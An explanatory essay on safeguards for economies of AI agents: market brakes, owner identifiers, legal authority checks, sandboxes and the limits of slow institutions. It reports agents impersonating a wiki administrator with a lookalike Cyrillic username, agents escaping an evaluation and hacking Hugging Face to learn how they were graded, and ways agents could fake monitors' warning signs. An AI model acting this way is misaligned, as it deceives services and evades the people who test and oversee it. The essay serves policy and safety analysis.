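Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect agents to trade tasks and services, and think that many limited agents could together become as capable as people at all kinds of work. They propose restrictions on these markets that tighten in stages. Software would monitor the markets for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. It would first raise the cost of transactions or cap the number of requests from the fastest agents. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

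In a hypothetical market, 5,000 agents arrange deliveries. Each normally sends two requests a minute, and one request in five leads to a booking. The market has three brakes.

| Requests per minute | Response |
|---|---|
| Over 20,000 | Each request costs one cent |
| Over 40,000 | Each agent may send at most 10 requests a minute |
| Over 100,000 | The market pauses everything except urgent deliveries, such as medicines |

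One morning a fault causes 100 agents to answer each other's counter-offers endlessly, with each agent sending ten requests a second. Total requests jump from 10,000 to 69,800 a minute, so the first two brakes apply. Without the cap, the fee would cost each faulty agent $6 a minute and each of the others two cents. The cap cuts the faulty agents' requests from 60,000 a minute to 1,000, and the market returns almost to normal without a pause.

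Both the fee and the cap can fail. If a program doesn't factor in cost, a fee has no effect until the program runs out of money. An owner can get around the cap by running 60 agents instead of one, and the market's operator can prevent this only if it can tell which agents belong to the same owner.

The brakes can also trigger when nothing is wrong. On the first morning of a holiday sale, each of the 5,000 agents might send 14 requests a minute, for a total of 70,000. The cap would then reject 20,000 genuine requests every minute.

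| Possible warning sign | Ordinary day | Faulty loop | Holiday sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 10,000 | 69,800 | 70,000 |
| Share of requests from the busiest 2% of agents | 2% | 86% | 2% |
| Requests per booking | 5 | 36 | 5 |

A stock exchange can use price as its main warning sign because everyone can see it, it reflects what many people will pay, and software can compare it with the price five minutes earlier. An economy of agents has no single number like this. In the delivery market, the number of requests per booking would distinguish the fault from the sale, because the market exists to arrange bookings.

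The same measure would have been misleading in the flash crash, when high-frequency traders were completing many trades but mostly reselling contracts to one another. It would also miss an agent that books deliveries normally while copying customers' addresses. Each market would therefore need warning signs suited to its own harms, and enough data from ordinary activity to establish what is normal. Agents might also learn to fake the signs. Two agents with the same owner could make and cancel sham bookings almost for free, whereas holding a share at the wrong price usually costs money.

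### Identifying agents and their owners

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares identifying an agent's owner to putting a licence plate on a car. Someone confirms who the owner is, then links that person or company to the agent or its actions. The owner's name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when needed, as internet providers can give customers' details to criminal investigators.

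The identifier would belong to one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools, because two copies of the same model can have different owners and behave differently. It could also link an agent to any helpers it creates. Without that link, an agent could split a harmful task among ten helpers, each of which would look harmless.

Services already identify many agents through the user's login or an access key. Each login or key usually works for only one service, so an agent that uses six websites may look like six unrelated customers. Internet addresses are also unreliable identifiers because they can change and several people can share one.

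Usernames are easy to imitate. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May 2026 they created an account whose username matched an administrator's except for one letter, which they replaced with a nearly identical Cyrillic character. A cryptographic identifier would prevent this trick, although someone could still steal a valid one.

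An identifier could carry certificates stating, for instance, which tools an agent can use or how much autonomy its owner has given it. For these certificates to be reliable, the certifier has to be honest and competent. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

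*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that nobody has registered. An authority gives the agent text containing a distinctive marker, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for that marker. In tests on real agents, simple word markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection. For owners who filter or rewrite the text, the researchers designed markers that depend on meaning, so that removing them also makes the agent worse at its task. The method needs a provider with records to search, so it would not find someone running a model on their own computer.

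Investigators would also need to know what each agent did. Tomašev and colleagues propose a shared log in which every entry includes a code computed from the previous entry. Anyone who changed an old entry would have to change all the later ones. Such a log could have helped show why the vaccines in the earlier example spoiled. But it would prove only what the tracking tool had recorded about the depot, so someone would still have to check the depot itself.

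Chan and colleagues also suggest giving agents a separate entrance to online services. If a malicious program spread from agent to agent, a service could close that entrance and stay open to people. Services could attract agents to the agent entrance with simpler pages and higher request limits, but Chan and colleagues warn that this might have to happen soon, before agents can easily use websites built for people.

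### Checking legal authority before each act

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that identifying an agent is not enough. Current systems can show that an agent has technical permission to place an order, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to give permission.

One proposed architecture starts with an independent public registry that links each agent to a person or company. A legal document sets out what the agent may do, partly in a form that software can read. Before each important action, software checks it against the document and enforces the result.

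Suppose a shop lets its agent spend $10,000 a week with approved suppliers. If the agent has spent $9,500 and tries to order another $800 of stock, the software blocks the order before it reaches the supplier. The agent also carries proof of its authority, which the supplier's software can check independently. If the owner withdraws that authority, suppliers who check will refuse the agent's orders even if the agent is still running.

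Software can check a spending limit by comparing two numbers, but if the document tells the agent to pay a "reasonable" price, the software has to interpret the word and may get it wrong. Blycha and colleagues say that the benefits grow with the share of participants who register. They also oppose letting AI companies run the registry, because the companies would then control the rules for their own products. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues were still testing the architecture in simulations.

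| Purpose | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the owner | Logins, access keys, banks' identity checks, companies' internal systems for identifying agents | An identifier that works across services, and a public registry |
| Record actions | Monitoring by developers and computing providers | A shared log that nobody can secretly alter |
| Check authority | Technical permissions and ordinary contracts | A legal check before each important act |
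| Slow or stop agents | Limits on requests, controls on single agents, halts on exchanges | Brakes across a whole economy of agents |
| Undo mistakes | Reversal of fraudulent bank and card payments | A general way to reverse agents' actions |

Undoing mistakes can make people careless. If a bank reversed every payment an agent made by mistake, the agent's owner would have less reason to supervise it. Chan and colleagues suggest making owners pay part of the cost, like the excess on an insurance policy. Sellers also need to know when a sale is final, and physical injuries can't be reversed.

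### Keeping agents out

Banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. Blycha and colleagues quote a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who said the industry had no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer had authorised or deciding who is liable. Until such standards exist, a ban is a reasonable way to avoid payments that nobody can recover. But a ban also takes help away from customers who can't easily use the bank's website, and others may give an agent their password anyway.

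Developers can also confine agents to a sandbox, a closed environment with few connections to the outside. In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a sandbox system that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. An agent that had taken over its own machine could not easily disable a quarantine run from separate hardware.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a larger sandbox for whole markets, with controlled connections to banks and the internet. An agent that can't affect anything outside the sandbox is safe but has little economic use, and every connection that makes it useful could also let it escape. They recommend starting with narrow, easily controlled uses.

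### False alarms and shared faults

Even accurate automatic safeguards can often stop harmless activity. Suppose software checks a market every second, around the clock, and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. That is about 32 false alarms a year. If there are two real emergencies a year, roughly 94% of its stops will be mistakes. A higher threshold for stopping trading would reduce the false alarms but might cause the software to miss an emergency.

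According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That made the condition look easy to predict in tests, but a warning is of little use once treatment has begun.

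Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated, and to trust automated systems too readily. A second AI system could check the first, but it may make the same mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues rely on several layers of safeguards, which works well if the layers fail for different reasons. Four independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss one in 10,000. But if all four run on the same model, and that model overlooks a particular 1% of harmful actions, at least one in 100 gets through. When two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so a supervisor built from a different model may not be independent either.

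Speed also makes it harder to give reasons or hear an appeal. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit money before taking on high-risk tasks and lose it if an AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. The market could also immediately freeze an agent's assets and cancel its identity. A courier company blocked by mistake at 9 a.m. and cleared at 5 p.m. would regain access but lose the day's business. It might not learn what went wrong, because Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the details of monitoring from agents to prevent them from exploiting the system. An independent reviewer with access to those details could hear the appeal, but the review would happen at human speed.

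Robodebt was an Australian scheme that automated the recovery of supposed overpayments from people on welfare. Blycha and colleagues cite it as a case of automated decisions causing widespread harm without adequate legal control. One mistaken debt notice may be easy to correct, but correcting many thousands takes far longer than sending them.

Stopping agents can be dangerous once people depend on them. A pause on "non-essential" activity requires someone to decide in advance what is essential. An order for printer paper can usually wait a day, but not if a clinic needs the paper for prescriptions. A pause can also leave a task half finished, such as when an agent has cancelled one medicine supplier but hasn't yet arranged another. Agents whose work can't safely stop midway need a safe state to return to and a person or simpler program that can take over.

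### Whether slow institutions buy time

These costs would be easier to manage if institutions could introduce new safeguards gradually, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they can. They argue that AI takes time to spread because a new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. In safety-critical fields, regulation slows adoption further. They cite the circuit breakers introduced after the flash crash as evidence that regulators can respond when new dangers appear.

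Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to intervene in between. They also distinguish access from use, noting that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on a given day.

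*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of this, including that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life. For safeguards, the more serious objection is that agents already act outside the institutions that are supposed to slow them.

Evidence from large firms mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A 2025 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, cited by Blycha and colleagues, found that only 2% of 1,500 large organisations had fully scaled up their use of agents. The Bank of England's survey likewise found very few financial firms using agents with broad autonomy. The banks that block outside agents are also behaving as the theory predicts.

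However, official figures may miss a lot. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have staff using agents without permission, though they give no count. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Downloads do not show how much people use these tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about access.

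The incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the claim that risks arise only at deployment. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. No hospital, bank or regulator had a chance to delay these agents, because they were still being tested. If giving an agent a route to the internet counts as deployment, then the caution of later customers offers no protection, and safety depends entirely on the developer's test procedures.

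Slow adoption limits how many agents an institution uses, but not how many outsiders send to it. An agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health insurer, and this didn't require the insurer to use agents itself. Courts that forbid judges to draft opinions with AI still receive complaints written with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool than for a public website that anyone's agent can reach.

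Institutions also have to use the time they have. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit came quickly, although the case may take years. Incident reporting looks less ready. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported even in the EU unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind, and that US state laws may also be poorly equipped to handle them.

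The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. A new emergency response team was publicly announced within five weeks, but it began with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of teams that trusted one another took about 15 years. The essay argues that failures are valuable when they teach useful lessons while the damage is still limited, but that there will probably be less time to learn from this one.

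Some future attacks may have no company behind them to explain what happened. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The response to such a worm would depend on the victims' own defences and how quickly they could warn one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour preparing through ordinary policy and building society's ability to withstand failures. But their May 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in this. Narayanan (2026) also says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the theory holds unless there is a sudden break, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.
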